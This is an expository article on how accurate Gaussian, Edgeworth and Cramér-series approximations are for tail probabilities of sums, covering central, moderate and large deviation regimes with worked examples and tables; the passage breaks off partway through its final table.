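# When tail approximations can be trusted: central, moderate and large deviations

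## What makes an approximation to a tail probability trustworthy?

A tail probability is the chance that a random quantity lands far from its average, such as a coin coming up heads 750 times in 1,000 tosses or an insurer's yearly claims reaching twice their usual total. Such quantities are often sums of many small contributions, and the usual way to estimate their probabilities is to treat the sum as Gaussian (normally distributed). This works very well near the average, but far from it the estimate can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Mathematicians have developed other approximations for the tails, including the Edgeworth expansion, which adds correction terms to the Gaussian; a series due to Harald Cramér; and the theory of large deviations. Statisticians and physicists have used these tools for decades. The question of when to trust them now also comes up for neural networks, because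 the outputs that worry people most may be too rare to turn up in a test.

Which approximation to trust depends on how far into the tail the event lies, how many terms the sum has, and what "accurate" means.

### The sum and its distances

Let S be the sum of n independent contributions with the same distribution, each rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance n and standard deviation √n, and the standardised sum is Z = S/√n. On this scale, a threshold at x is x standard deviations of the sum from its mean. The distance per contribution, x/√n, is how far each contribution must be from its own mean, on average, for the sum to reach the threshold.

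Each toss of a fair coin contributes +1 for heads or −1 for tails. Sixty heads in 100 tosses give a sum of 20, which is x = 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the distance per contribution is 0.2. For three quarters of the tosses to be heads, the sum must reach n/2, so x = √n/2. That is 5 standard deviations for 100 tosses and 50 for 10,000, but the distance per contribution is 0.5 in both cases.

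### Why a small absolute error is not enough

By the central limit theorem, the probability that Z is at most x tends, for every fixed x, to the Gaussian probability Φ(x) as n grows. The theorem is only a limit, with no information about how fast the gap closes. The Berry–Esseen bound fills that in. If β is the average of |X|³ for one standardised contribution X, then for every x and every n

|P(Z ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C·β/√n

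with a constant C that does not depend on the distribution. Mathematicians have worked on C for a long time. The list of records on the page *The Berry–Esseen constant* starts at 0.82 in 1967 and ends at 0.4690 in 2013, and Esseen showed in 1956 that no value below about 0.4097 can work. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, proved that 0.4097 is enough once n passes a threshold that is the same for all distributions, though the threshold they give is about exp(10¹⁷). Whether it is enough for every n remains open.

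The Berry–Esseen bound doesn't help with rare events. Since β is never smaller than one, the bound is at best 0.00047 with a million contributions. If the Gaussian estimate for an event is 10⁻⁹, that bound allows a true probability anywhere from zero to about 470,000 times the estimate. Bringing the bound down to 10⁻⁹ takes more than 2 × 10¹⁷ contributions, and even the best possible constant would reduce that number by only about a quarter.

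A better proof cannot remove the 1/√n from the bound. A million tosses of a fair coin give exactly half heads with probability about 0.0008. The chance of at most half heads is therefore about 0.5004, while the Gaussian gives 0.5, and this error of 0.0004 is nearly as large as the bound permits. The bound must hold for all x at once, so it has to allow for this error at the centre of the distribution even when x is in the tail. The Gaussian may be far more accurate in the tail, but the bound cannot guarantee it.

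### Relative error and logarithmic accuracy

The absolute error is the difference between the estimated and the true probability. If an event has probability 10⁻⁹, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only 10⁻⁹ but is useless. The relative error divides the difference by the true probability, so the estimate of zero has a relative error of 100%. For rare events, the ratio of the two probabilities is often clearer, and a ratio between one half and two is usually a good result.

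Jing, Shao and Wang (2003), in *Self-Normalized Cramér-Type Large Deviations for Independent Random Variables*, distinguish the classical results that control absolute error, Berry–Esseen bounds and Edgeworth expansions, from Cramér-type theorems, which control relative error. They warn that Edgeworth expansions can be very inaccurate for tail probabilities, which are usually the probabilities one wants in their application, a resampling method called the bootstrap.

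A third standard, logarithmic accuracy, is weaker than relative error. It requires the ratio of the logarithms of the estimated and true probabilities to tend to one. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related definition: two sequences are logarithmically equivalent if they agree up to factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any exponential in n. For probabilities that fall exponentially with n, the two definitions are equivalent, and an approximation can be wrong by a factor of √n, or even n¹⁰, and still satisfy them.

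A sum of waiting times makes the cost concrete. Let each contribution be an exponential waiting time (the time until a radioactive atom decays, for example), take a million of them, and set the threshold at x = 30. The leading exponent of the Gaussian tail is −x²/2 = −450. Döring, Jansen and Schubert (2021), in *The Method of Cumulants for the Normal Approximation*, work out the exponent for exactly this kind of sum, and it is

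−(x√n − n·ln(1 + x/√n)) ≈ −441.2.

The two exponents differ by about 2%, and this relative difference tends to zero as n grows if x grows no faster than n^(1/4), so the Gaussian approximation has logarithmic accuracy here. But the exponents differ by 8.8 in absolute terms, which makes the true probability about 6,600 times the Gaussian one. Along x = n^(1/4), the ratio of the probabilities grows without limit even though the ratio of their logarithms tends to one.

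Both probabilities in this example are below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, too small to matter in practice. At ordinary levels of rarity the problem is milder but still real, even for an exactly Gaussian variable. For large x the Gaussian tail is close to exp(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)), which is within 3% of the true value at x = 6. Logarithmic accuracy permits keeping only the exponential, but at x = 6 that gives an answer 15 times too large. *Sharp Asymptotic Estimates for Expectations, Probabilities, and Mean First Passage Times* (2021) supplies the missing factor for systems disturbed by small random noise. The stated reason is that almost all applications in physics, chemistry, biology and engineering need the probability itself, not only its exponential scaling.

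The table gives the Gaussian distances that correspond to a few probabilities. The third column shows how far exp(−x²/2) alone overshoots each probability. The last column gives the number of contributions at which the Berry–Esseen bound falls to the size of the probability, in the most favourable case, β = 1.

| Probability of exceeding the threshold | x under a Gaussian | exp(−x²/2) is too large by a factor of | n at which the Berry–Esseen bound equals the probability |
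|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.09 | 8.4 | 2.2 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 | 11 | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 12 | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 15 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |

In a normal tail, an event a million times rarer can lie only about twice as far out, so a small error in the distance x causes a large error in the probability. If the true distance is 5.4 standard deviations and someone puts it at 6, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than thirty, even if the shape of the distribution is exactly right.

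### Cumulants

To say how far a sum is from Gaussian, and in what way, one needs a description of its shape. Cumulants provide it. Write E for the average and define the cumulant generating function of a random quantity X as K(t) = ln E[exp(tX)]. Expanded in powers of t it reads

K(t) = κ1·t + κ2·t²/2 + κ3·t³/6 + κ4·t⁴/24 + …

and the coefficients κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on are the cumulants. The first is the mean and the second the variance. For a quantity of variance one, κ3 is the skewness, which measures asymmetry, and κ4 is the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. A standard Gaussian has K(t) = t²/2 exactly, so all its cumulants from the third on are zero.

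Cumulants are convenient because they add for independent variables. If X and Y are independent, the average of exp(tX)·exp(tY) is the product of the two averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Multiplying X by a number λ multiplies its j-th cumulant by λ to the power j. In the standardised sum, adding n contributions multiplies each cumulant by n, and dividing by √n multiplies the j-th one by n^(−j/2). The skewness of the sum is therefore κ3/√n and its excess kurtosis κ4/n, and higher cumulants shrink faster still. This is another way to see the central limit theorem, at least for distributions whose cumulants all exist, because every cumulant that distinguishes the sum from a Gaussian tends to zero as n grows, with the skewness shrinking most slowly.

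An exponential waiting time has κ3 = 2 and κ4 = 6. The sum of 100 such times has skewness 0.2 and excess kurtosis 0.06, and the sum of 10,000 has skewness 0.02 and excess kurtosis 0.0006. A fair coin has κ3 = 0, because it is symmetric, and κ4 = −2. After 100 tosses, the first four standardized cumulants of the number of heads differ from those of a normal distribution only in the excess kurtosis, which is −0.02.

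Small cumulants are not enough to make the tail Gaussian, because t matters too. The probability of exceeding x depends mainly on K(t) near t = x, where the cubic term is κ3·x³/(6√n). In the example of a million waiting times, the cubic term at x = 30 is 9, which accounts for nearly all of the 8.8 error in the Gaussian exponent. At x = 6 it is only 0.072, and the Gaussian estimate is about 7% too low, although the Berry–Esseen bound for the same sum could not have ruled out an error by a factor of a million.

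One caveat about K(t) is that for some distributions, called heavy-tailed, the average of exp(t|X|) is infinite for every positive t. All other distributions are called light-tailed. Döring and colleagues instead define cumulants through the average of exp(itX), where i is the imaginary unit. That average is always finite, so a heavy-tailed distribution can still have some or even all of its cumulants. Even if it has all of them, the power series built from them may converge only at t = 0.

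### Three regimes, and a name with two meanings

Probabilists classify tail questions by how x changes as n grows. For central deviations, x stays of order one. For moderate deviations, x grows without limit but more slowly than √n, so the distance per contribution tends to zero. For large deviations, x grows in proportion to √n. Getting three quarters heads is a large deviation because the distance per contribution stays fixed at 0.5. In this regime, the probability falls roughly like exp(−n·I), where the rate function I depends on the whole distribution of a contribution, not just its variance.

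The regimes are defined for sequences of sums, but a real problem has one n and one x, so in practice one looks at x and x/√n together. An event at x = 6 needs an average shift of 0.006 standard deviations per contribution if there are a million contributions, and 0.6 if there are a hundred. The Gaussian approximation gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ in both cases, but there is much reason to trust it only when there are a million contributions.

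"Moderate deviations" also, confusingly, names two different kinds of result. A Cramér-type moderate deviation theorem concerns relative error. For light-tailed contributions, the ratio of the true tail probability to the Gaussian one tends to one as long as x is small compared with n^(1/6), a range that *Martingale central limit theorems in p-Wasserstein distance* (2026) describes as optimal. A moderate deviation principle concerns logarithms. For any sequence a that grows without limit but more slowly than √n, ln P(Z ≥ a·y) divided by a² tends to −y²/2 for each positive y. *Limit theorems for random points in a simplex* (2020) places this principle between the central limit theorem and the law of large numbers, and notes that it has the form of a large deviation principle on a different scale.

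*Cramér's moderate deviations for martingales with applications* (Fan and Shao, 2022) proves both kinds of result for martingales, which are sums in which each new term averages zero given everything before it. For sums of independent terms, the ratio theorem holds only up to about n^(1/6), while the principle holds almost up to √n. For the million waiting times, these limits are 10 and 1,000, so only the principle applies at x = 30. This is why the Gaussian could be right to 2% in the logarithm of the probability but wrong by a factor of thousands in the probability itself.

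The principle follows easily from the ratio estimate. *Moderate deviations via cumulants* (2010) takes logarithms of the estimate and divides by a², which makes the leftover terms vanish. *Cramér-Type Moderate Deviations for Engel's Series via a Martingale Approach* (2026) does the same for a way of expanding numbers into series. The ratio estimate can't be recovered from the principle, because dividing by a² removes the terms that determine the relative error.

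Titles are not much help in telling the results apart. Jing and colleagues use "large deviations" in their title, but prove one theorem about ratios of probabilities and another about ratios of logarithms. *Cramér Type Moderate Deviations for Random Fields* (2019) uses "normal deviation probability" as a synonym for the moderate kind, but makes the distinction explicit by referring to results "in non-logarithmic form". It is safer to check whether the formula compares two probabilities or only their logarithms.

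## How far out do the Gaussian and its Edgeworth corrections stay accurate?

For light-tailed contributions, the Gaussian tail has a small relative error as long as x is well below n^(1/6). If the contributions have no skewness, this limit rises to n^(1/4). Edgeworth corrections often make the estimate much more accurate within the limit, but they don't change the power of n.

The result grew out of insurance. Harald Cramér, who worked on actuarial mathematics all his life, knew that an insurer's total claims are roughly normal, but he needed the size of the error. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938), he studied the ratio of the true tail probability to the Gaussian one, P(Z > x)/(1 − Φ(x)), when x grows with n. The absolute error bound of his day guaranteed a ratio near one only while x stayed below about half of √(ln n), which is 1.9 standard deviations for a million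 contributions. Cramér wanted to handle x as large as a power of n.

### The theorem

He reached them on the condition that the contributions are light-tailed. His theorem expresses the ratio as the exponential of a power series in x, and the most widely used consequence keeps only the size of the leading term. Chen, Fang and Shao (2013), in *From Stein identities to moderate deviations*, take it from Valentin Petrov's 1975 book on sums of independent variables:

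P(Z > x)/(1 − Φ(x)) = 1 + O((1 + x³)/√n) for 0 ≤ x ≤ a·n^(1/6)

O(…) stands for an error no larger than a constant times the expression in brackets. That constant and the number a depend on the distribution of the contributions, but not on x or n.

Unlike the Berry–Esseen bound, this theorem controls the relative error, which shrinks like 1/√n at any fixed x. However, the bound grows like x³ as x increases. At the far end of the range x³/√n is a constant, so the theorem only guarantees that the error there is at most a constant multiple of the Gaussian estimate.

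Chen and colleagues describe both the range and the order of the error as optimal. Fan and Shao state Cramér's result as a bound on the logarithm of the ratio, which is at most a constant times (1 + x³)/√n for every x that is small compared with √n. The logarithm grows smoothly and stops being small when x reaches about n^(1/6), so the approximation does not fail abruptly there.

### Where the x³ comes from

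The proof uses exponential tilting, which reweights a distribution so that a rare value becomes typical. Let K be the cumulant generating function of the standardised sum Z. Multiply the probability of each value z by exp(t·z − K(t)), where the K(t) makes the new probabilities add up to one. The reweighted distribution has mean K′(t), so one can choose t to make this mean equal to x. Undoing the reweighting gives an exact formula:

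P(Z > x) = exp(K(t) − t·x) × A

where A is the average of exp(−t(Z − x)) under the reweighted distribution, counting only outcomes with Z above x. Nearly all the smallness of the probability sits in the exponential. The factor A concerns the centre of the reweighted distribution, where the ordinary central limit theorem works well.

For an exact Gaussian, K(t) = t²/2, so t = x and the exponential is exp(−x²/2). For a sum, the cumulants add further terms:

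K(t) = t²/2 + κ3·t³/(6√n) + κ4·t⁴/(24n) + …

Solving K′(t) = x now gives t = x − κ3·x²/(2√n) + …, a slightly different t. To leading order this shift doesn't matter, because t is the value that minimises K(t) − t·x, and a small step away from a minimum has only a second-order effect. One can therefore put t = x into the new cubic term, which gives

K(t) − t·x = −x²/2 + κ3·x³/(6√n) + …

The remaining factor A is close to its Gaussian counterpart. The Berry–Esseen bound, applied to the reweighted sum, leaves an absolute error of order 1/√n in A, and A itself is about 1/(x√(2π)) for large x. The relative error is then of order x/√n, which is much smaller than x³/√n once x is large. Altogether,

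P(Z > x) ≈ (1 − Φ(x)) · exp(κ3·x³/(6√n))

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence*, give the relative error of this formula as order (1 + x)/√n + x⁴/n for x up to a constant times n^(1/4).

The formula also shows why the boundary cannot be improved. At x = c·n^(1/6), the factor is exp(κ3·c³/6), which does not depend on n. With skewness 1, the true tail is 1.18 times the Gaussian tail at n^(1/6) and 3.8 times at twice that distance. Further out, as Cramér showed, the ratio of the true tail to the Gaussian tail goes to infinity if the skewness is positive and to zero if it is negative. In the lower tail the factor is exp(−κ3·x³/(6√n)), so the effect of skewness is reversed.

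If the contributions have a long upper tail, as insurance claims and waiting times do, the Gaussian underestimates the risk of a very high total.

### How many contributions a given distance needs

Setting the cubic term equal to the tolerated relative error ε gives a rule of thumb:

n ≈ κ3²·x⁶/(36·ε²)

With skewness 1, the Gaussian approximation needs 6⁶/(36 × 0.01) = 129,600 contributions to bring its error down to 10% at 6 standard deviations. The Berry–Esseen bound is no use at that distance with fewer than 10¹⁷ contributions.

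The required n grows as the sixth power of the distance from the mean, so going from 3 to 6 standard deviations multiplies it by 64. Doubling the skewness multiplies n by four, so waiting times, which have skewness 2, need about 520,000 contributions, compared with 130,000 at skewness 1. Halving the tolerated error also multiplies n by four.

Turned around, the rule gives the distance that a given n supports:

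x ≈ (6·ε·√n/|κ3|)^(1/3)

For a sum of terms with skewness 1, the Gaussian tail probability stays within about 10% of the true value out to 2.7 standard deviations with a thousand terms, 8.4 with a million, and 27 with a billion. The Gaussian probability of exceeding 2.7 standard deviations is about 1 in 260, so with a thousand terms the error reaches 10% for events that aren't especially rare. If an error of a factor of two is acceptable, far fewer terms are needed, about 2,700 at 6 standard deviations and skewness 1.

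The rule requires an accurate value for the skewness of a single contribution. Someone who can observe only the sum can use its skewness instead, since that already equals κ3/√n. The logarithm of the ratio is then the skewness of the sum times x³/6, so at x = 6 a skewness of 0.003 is enough for a 10% error. A skewness that small is hard to measure. With N independent samples from a near-Gaussian distribution, the sampling error of the estimated skewness is about √(6/N), so even reducing that error to 0.003 takes more than 600,000 samples.

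### Contributions without skewness

If κ3 = 0, the cubic term disappears and the logarithm of the ratio is about κ4·x⁴/(24n), which stays small as long as x is small compared with n^(1/4). For a million contributions, the boundary moves from 10 standard deviations to about 32.

Elezović (2026), in *Absolute deviations of the binomial about a prescribed centre*, notes that the n^(1/6) boundary is sharp for every biased coin, and that the range extends to n^(1/4) for a fair one. A fair coin has κ4 = −2, so the correction factor is exp(−x⁴/(12n)), which Liu and colleagues use as an example. The factor is below one because a sum of bounded terms has thinner tails than a Gaussian.

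The required number of contributions becomes n ≈ |κ4|·x⁴/(24·ε). The table compares this with the rule for skewed contributions. The first two columns of required n assume skewness 1, and the last assumes zero skewness and excess kurtosis 1.

| Gaussian tail probability | x | n for a 10% error, skewness 1 | n for a factor of two, skewness 1 | n for a 10% error, no skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
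| 10⁻³ | 3.09 | 2,400 | 50 | 38 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 | 17,000 | 350 | 140 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 32,000 | 670 | 210 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 130,000 | 2,700 | 540 |

The entries below a few hundred are rough, since the terms that the rules leave out are not negligible for such short sums.

The first problem with the last column is that real contributions are rarely exactly symmetric, and as n grows, even a little skewness eventually matters more than the kurtosis. The cubic term exceeds the quartic one whenever x/√n is below 4|κ3/κ4|. With a skewness of 0.01 and an excess kurtosis of 1, the cubic term is larger at x = 30 for a million contributions, but the quartic term is still larger at x = 6 for 10,000.

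For sums that take only evenly spaced values, such as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, an error of order x/√n that the cubic term usually hides also becomes noticeable. The rule requires about 1,100 fair tosses at x = 6, but with that many tosses the tail probability still shifts by nearly 20% up or down depending on whether the threshold value itself is included. Moving the threshold by half a step before applying the Gaussian, the usual continuity correction, removes most of this error.

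### Dependence and somewhat heavier tails

The n^(1/6) boundary also holds under weaker conditions than those given so far. Chen and colleagues prove it for independent contributions X when the average of exp(t√|X|) is finite for some positive t, which allows some heavy-tailed distributions. The square root is enough because the chance that a single contribution carries the whole sum becomes comparable to the Gaussian tail only around the boundary. To carry the sum to x = n^(1/6), one contribution has to be of size n^(2/3), which has probability about exp(−t·n^(1/3)), while the Gaussian tail at that distance is about exp(−n^(1/3)/2).

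They also treat several dependent sums, such as the number of 1s in the binary form of a random whole number between 0 and a million. Their bound for this sum has the familiar form, but it depends on the number of binary digits, which is 20, rather than on the million possible numbers. Since 20^(1/6) is about 1.6, the theorem is almost useless in the tail of this sum.

Another example is the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each of n spins points up or down and influences all the others equally. Above the critical temperature, the Gaussian approximation to the total magnetisation stays accurate over the same n^(1/6) range as for an independent sum. Exactly at the critical temperature, with no external field, the magnetisation's limiting distribution isn't Gaussian, so no correction can make a Gaussian tail accurate.

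### The Edgeworth expansion

The Edgeworth expansion, a long-standing tool in practical statistics, estimates the Gaussian's error so that it can be subtracted. *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) dates the expansion to Francis Edgeworth's work of 1907, while Fernando and Liverani (2018), in *Edgeworth expansions for weakly dependent random variables*, trace the formal derivation to Chebyshev in 1859.

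The expansion starts from the average of exp(itZ), the characteristic function, which determines the distribution completely. Written with cumulants, it is

exp(−t²/2) · exp(κ3·(it)³/(6√n) + κ4·(it)⁴/(24n) + …)

The first factor belongs to the Gaussian. The second is close to one when n is large, so Edgeworth's recipe is to expand it in powers of 1/√n:

1 + κ3·(it)³/(6√n) + [κ4·(it)⁴/24 + κ3²·(it)⁶/72]/n + …

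Then one transforms back term by term. Each power of it turns into a polynomial in x times the Gaussian density φ(x) = exp(−x²/2)/√(2π). With the first two corrections, the tail is

P(Z > x) ≈ 1 − Φ(x) + φ(x) · { κ3·(x² − 1)/(6√n) + [κ4·(x³ − 3x)/24 + κ3²·(x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x)/72]/n }

The 1/√n term corrects for skewness, and the 1/n term contains the kurtosis and a second-order effect of the skewness. According to *A Uniform-in-P Edgeworth Expansion under Weak Cramér Conditions* (2018), before the Fourier transform is inverted, the j-th term is a polynomial of degree 3j that involves cumulants only up to order j + 2. Each extra term therefore requires one more cumulant.

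For the sum of a million waiting times at x = 6, the skewness correction raises the Gaussian estimate by 7.2% and the 1/n correction by another 0.2%. Together they remove almost all of the plain Gaussian's 7% shortfall.

The skewness correction can also be used to choose n. *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* uses its size to estimate the Gaussian's absolute error, then solves for the n that brings this estimate below a chosen tolerance. The error is largest at x = 0, where the correction is κ3/(6√(2πn)), so a skewness of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01 require only about 44 contributions. That is enough for ordinary probabilities to within a percentage point. At x = 6 with 44 contributions, however, the cubic term in the exponent is 5.4, and the Gaussian estimate is useless. Comparing the correction at x = 6 with the tail probability there again gives the requirement of about 130,000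 contributions.

The Edgeworth expansion needs a smoothness condition that Cramér's tail theorem doesn't. Fernando and Liverani recall that, for independent and identically distributed terms, the expansion with one correction exists exactly when the terms' possible values do not all lie on an evenly spaced grid. Coin tosses do not meet this condition. Near the centre, the distribution function of the number of heads jumps at each possible count by an amount of order 1/√n. The first correction is of the same order, so a smooth curve cannot match the jumps to that accuracy. Sums on a grid have a separate expansion for the probability of each value.

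### What the remainder guarantees

With k corrections, the expansion has a remainder that becomes negligible compared with n^(−k/2) as n grows, uniformly over all x. This bounds the absolute error, and the bound stays the same as x increases while the tail probability shrinks.

Fernando and Liverani compare the Gaussian tail with the remainder. At x = √(c·ln n), the tail is n^(−c/2) up to a logarithmic factor. If c is less than k, the tail is larger than the remainder, and the ratio of true to Gaussian probability tends to one. If c is greater than k, the remainder may be larger than the probability, and the theorem doesn't bound the relative error. The general theorem therefore guarantees relative accuracy only up to about √(k·ln n) standard deviations.

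For a million contributions, this distance is 3.7 with one correction, 5.3 with two and 7.4 with four. Reaching n^(1/6) = 10 would take eight corrections. Two corrections cover events more likely than about one in a million, and with a billion contributions they would cover events only down to about one in a billion.

The guarantee is this weak because it requires only k + 2 finite moments, so it also covers heavy-tailed distributions. For a power-law distribution with barely that many moments, the approximation does fail at about this distance, because the probability of a single extreme contribution overtakes the Gaussian tail probability. For light-tailed contributions with a smooth enough distribution, Cramér used a slightly stronger version with a remainder of order n^(−(k+1)/2), which extends the guaranteed distance to √((k+1)·ln n). That distance still grows more slowly than any power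 of n.

This limit matters in privacy accounting, where an analyst runs n private computations on the same data and asks how well an outsider could tell whether one person's record was included. The total leakage is a sum of n terms, and *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) approximates it with an Edgeworth expansion. Two corrections reduce the approximation error from order n^(−1/2) to order n^(−3/2), but the paper states that this rate does not extend to false-alarm probabilities close to 0 or 1.

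### Why more terms do not move the boundary

For light-tailed sums, the expansion does better than its general theorem promises. Cramér's theorem controls the ratio directly, so one can check each correction against it. The highest power of x in the k-th correction comes from the skewness alone, and it is

φ(x) · κ3^k · x^(3k−1)/(k!·6^k·n^(k/2))

Dividing this by the Gaussian tail, which is about φ(x)/x for large x, gives the relative correction u^k/k!, where u = κ3·x³/(6√n).

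These are the terms of the power series for exp(u), the factor from the tilting argument. In the tail, then, the Edgeworth expansion in effect replaces exp(u) with the first few terms of 1 + u + u²/2 + …. If x is small compared with n^(1/6), u is small, and each added term reduces the error by a large factor. Once x is comparable to n^(1/6), u no longer shrinks as n grows, and neither does the error from the missing terms. With zero skewness, the same argument applies to powers of x⁴/n, and the boundary stays at n^(1/4).

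The table gives the estimated ratio of the true tail to the Gaussian tail at distances of one, two and three times n^(1/6), for skewness 1 and a million contributions. The estimates keep only the leading power of x in each correction.

| Distance from the mean | One correction | Two corrections | Full factor exp(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 above | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 20 above | 2.33 | 3.22 | 3.79 |
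| 30 above | 5.5 | 15.6 | 90 |
| 10 below | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 20 below | −0.33 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 30 below | −3.5 | 6.6 | 0.011 |

For a billion contributions the same entries would appear at 32, 63 and 95 standard deviations.

Edgeworth corrections still help at a fixed n, because they increase the constant in front of n^(1/6). For skewness 1, the error in the upper tail stays within 10% up to about 0.9·n^(1/6) for the plain Gaussian, 1.5·n^(1/6) with one correction and 1.9·n^(1/6) with two. Because n enters through a sixth root, even a modest increase in the constant greatly reduces the number of contributions needed to reach a given x. At x = 6, one correction reduces that number from about 130,000 to roughly 5,000, provided the higher cumulants are not large.

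In the lower half of the table, at 20 standard deviations below the mean, one correction gives a negative probability. A second correction makes the estimate positive again, but it is more than twice the true value there and about 600 times the true value at 30 standard deviations below. The factor exp(u) can never be negative, so it is safer to leave the skewness term in the exponent than to expand it.

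## Which approximation works beyond the reach of the Gaussian?

Beyond about n^(1/6) standard deviations, the Gaussian approximation to the tail of a light-tailed sum needs a correction factor, the exponential of the Cramér series. At x standard deviations, the series starts with the skewness term κ3·x³/(6√n) and continues with higher powers of x, whose coefficients come from the higher cumulants. With the whole series included, the relative error is small whenever x is small compared with √n. Three or four terms are enough at most distances of practical interest.

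### Tilt, approximate, undo the tilt

The derivation uses the same tilting argument that gave the skewness term, but keeps the rest of the exponent. As before, we first choose t so that the mean of the tilted sum, K′(t), equals x. The tilted sum has variance K″(t). Tilting the sum tilts each contribution separately, because exp(t·Z) is a product of n factors. The contributions therefore stay independent and identically distributed, so the central limit theorem still applies.

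For example, with 1,000 exponential waiting times, each with average one, the threshold x = 6 is a total of about 1,190. Tilting an exponential waiting time gives another exponential waiting time with a longer average. A total of 1,190 becomes typical when this average is 1.19, which requires t = 5.04. Cramér took the idea of tilting from insurance mathematics, where F. Esscher had used a similar transformation in 1932.

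The second step is to apply the normal approximation to the tilted sum, whose centre now lies at the threshold.

The third step undoes the tilt. The exact formula was P(Z > x) = exp(K(t) − t·x) × A, where A is the tilted average of exp(−t(Z − x)) over outcomes above x. If one replaces the tilted sum with a Gaussian of mean x and standard deviation σ = √K″(t), then

A ≈ exp(t²σ²/2) · (1 − Φ(tσ))

The product tσ is very close to x. With positive skewness, t is smaller than x by a fraction κ3·x/(2√n), and σ is larger than one by the same fraction, so the two shifts cancel to first order. In the example, 5.04 × 1.19 is 6 again, and for waiting times the cancellation is exact. Putting x in place of tσ gives

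P(Z > x) = exp(L(x)) · (1 − Φ(x)) · (1 + O((1 + x)/√n)) for x small compared with √n

where L(x) = x²/2 + K(t) − t·x. The error term comes mostly from the second step.

It remains to express L through the cumulants. The slope of L at x is x − t, because the terms that involve the change in t cancel when K′(t) = x. Solving K′(t) = x as a power series gives

t = x − κ3·x²/(2√n) − (κ4 − 3κ3²)·x³/(6n) − …

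and integrating x − t gives the Cramér series:

L(x) = κ3·x³/(6√n) + (κ4 − 3κ3²)·x⁴/(24n) + (κ5 − 10κ3κ4 + 15κ3³)·x⁵/(120·n^(3/2)) + …

For the lower tail, one uses L(−x), which reverses the sign of the odd powers.

The skewness enters the x⁴ term because the t that minimizes K(t) − t·x differs from x. Using t = x instead overestimates the minimum by κ3²·x⁴/(8n) to leading order. Waiting times have a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, so κ4 − 3κ3² is −6. The x⁴ term therefore makes their upper tail lighter, although the fourth cumulant alone would make it heavier.

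For 1,000 waiting times at x = 6, the first three terms of the series are 2.277, −0.324 and 0.049. With no terms, the estimated ratio of the true tail to the Gaussian tail is 1. Adding the terms one at a time changes the estimate to 9.7, 7.0 and 7.40, and the full series gives 7.36. One Edgeworth correction, with only its leading power of x, would give just 3.3.

### What Cramér proved and what Petrov added

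Cramér proved a slightly weaker theorem in 1938. The Berry–Esseen bound did not exist yet, so the best absolute error bound available for the second step was of order ln n/√n. His relative error was therefore of order x·ln n/√n, and his range stopped short of √n/ln n. For a million contributions, that limit is 72 standard deviations instead of 1,000. He could remove the logarithm only for contributions whose distribution has a part with a density. This excludes coin tosses, and he acknowledged that earlier results of Khintchine and Lévy on repeated trials reached slightly further than his.

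*Generalization of Cramér's limit theorem* (Petrov, 1954) removed the logarithm for all light-tailed contributions, which gives the theorem in the form above, and allowed contributions with different distributions. *The asymptotic behavior of large deviation probabilities* (Petrov, 1968) again treated different distributions and generalised both Cramér's theorem and Petrov's 1954 theorem.

Only one side of the distribution has to be light-tailed. Petrov (1965), in *On the probabilities of large deviations for sums of independent random variables*, assumed that the average of exp(tX) is finite for t in some interval above zero and set no condition for negative t. For the upper tail of an insurer's claims, very large claims must therefore be exponentially rare, but the lower tail can be heavy.

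The negative tail still matters somewhat. *Cramér moderate deviation expansion for martingales with one-sided Sakhanenko's condition* (Fan, Grama and Liu, 2019) requires exponential moments only above zero and a finite moment of order 2 + ρ overall, with ρ between 0 and 1. The Gaussian then has a small relative error up to about n^(ρ/(4+2ρ)). This is the familiar n^(1/6) for ρ = 1 but only n^(1/10) for ρ = 1/2, so with a million contributions the Gaussian is accurate to a distance of order 4 instead of 10. Fan and colleagues also show that the logarithm Petrov removed cannot always be removed for martingales. In an example of Bolthausen's, a martingale with bounded steps has an absolute error as large as ln n/√n, even at the centre.

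Hu, Petrov and Robinson show in *On large deviations of sums of independent random variables* that leaving tσ as it is in the formula for A also reduces the relative error from order x/√n to order 1/√n. They assume a finite fourth moment and a smoothness condition that rules out sums on a grid, such as coin tosses, for which the error really is of order x/√n.

Although the Gaussian can be wrong by a large factor at these distances, it still describes how quickly the tail falls near x. Cramér showed that, if the sum exceeds x, the chance that it does so by less than c/x tends to 1 − exp(−c), as it does for a Gaussian. This is because the logarithm of the tail has slope −t, and t/x tends to one when x/√n tends to zero. For finite n, t can differ noticeably from x. For the 1,000 waiting times at x = 6, t is about 5.04, so extrapolating from there with the Gaussian slope of −6 would soon go wrong.

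### How many cumulants each distance needs

Each coefficient of the series depends only on cumulants up to its own order. As Döring and colleagues note, the coefficient of x^j is a polynomial in κ3, …, κj. Someone who knows the cumulants up to order J can therefore compute every term up to x^J, and the first missing term is a constant times

x^(J+1)/n^((J−1)/2)

The relative error vanishes only if this term tends to zero, which happens when x is small compared with n^((J−1)/(2(J+1))). With the mean and variance alone (J = 2), the exponent is 1/6, as for the plain Gaussian. Including the skewness raises it to 1/4, the fourth cumulant to 3/10 and the fifth to 1/3. The exponent approaches 1/2 as J grows but never reaches it.

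The table applies this to waiting times, for which the coefficient of x^j is exactly ±1/j. The signs alternate, so as long as the terms keep shrinking, the error in the exponent is at most the size of the first omitted term.

| Cumulants used, up to order | Small relative error for x well below | Distance at which the error reaches 10%, a million waiting times | Waiting times needed for a 10% error at x = 6 |
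|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian alone) | n^(1/6) | 6.7 | 520,000 |
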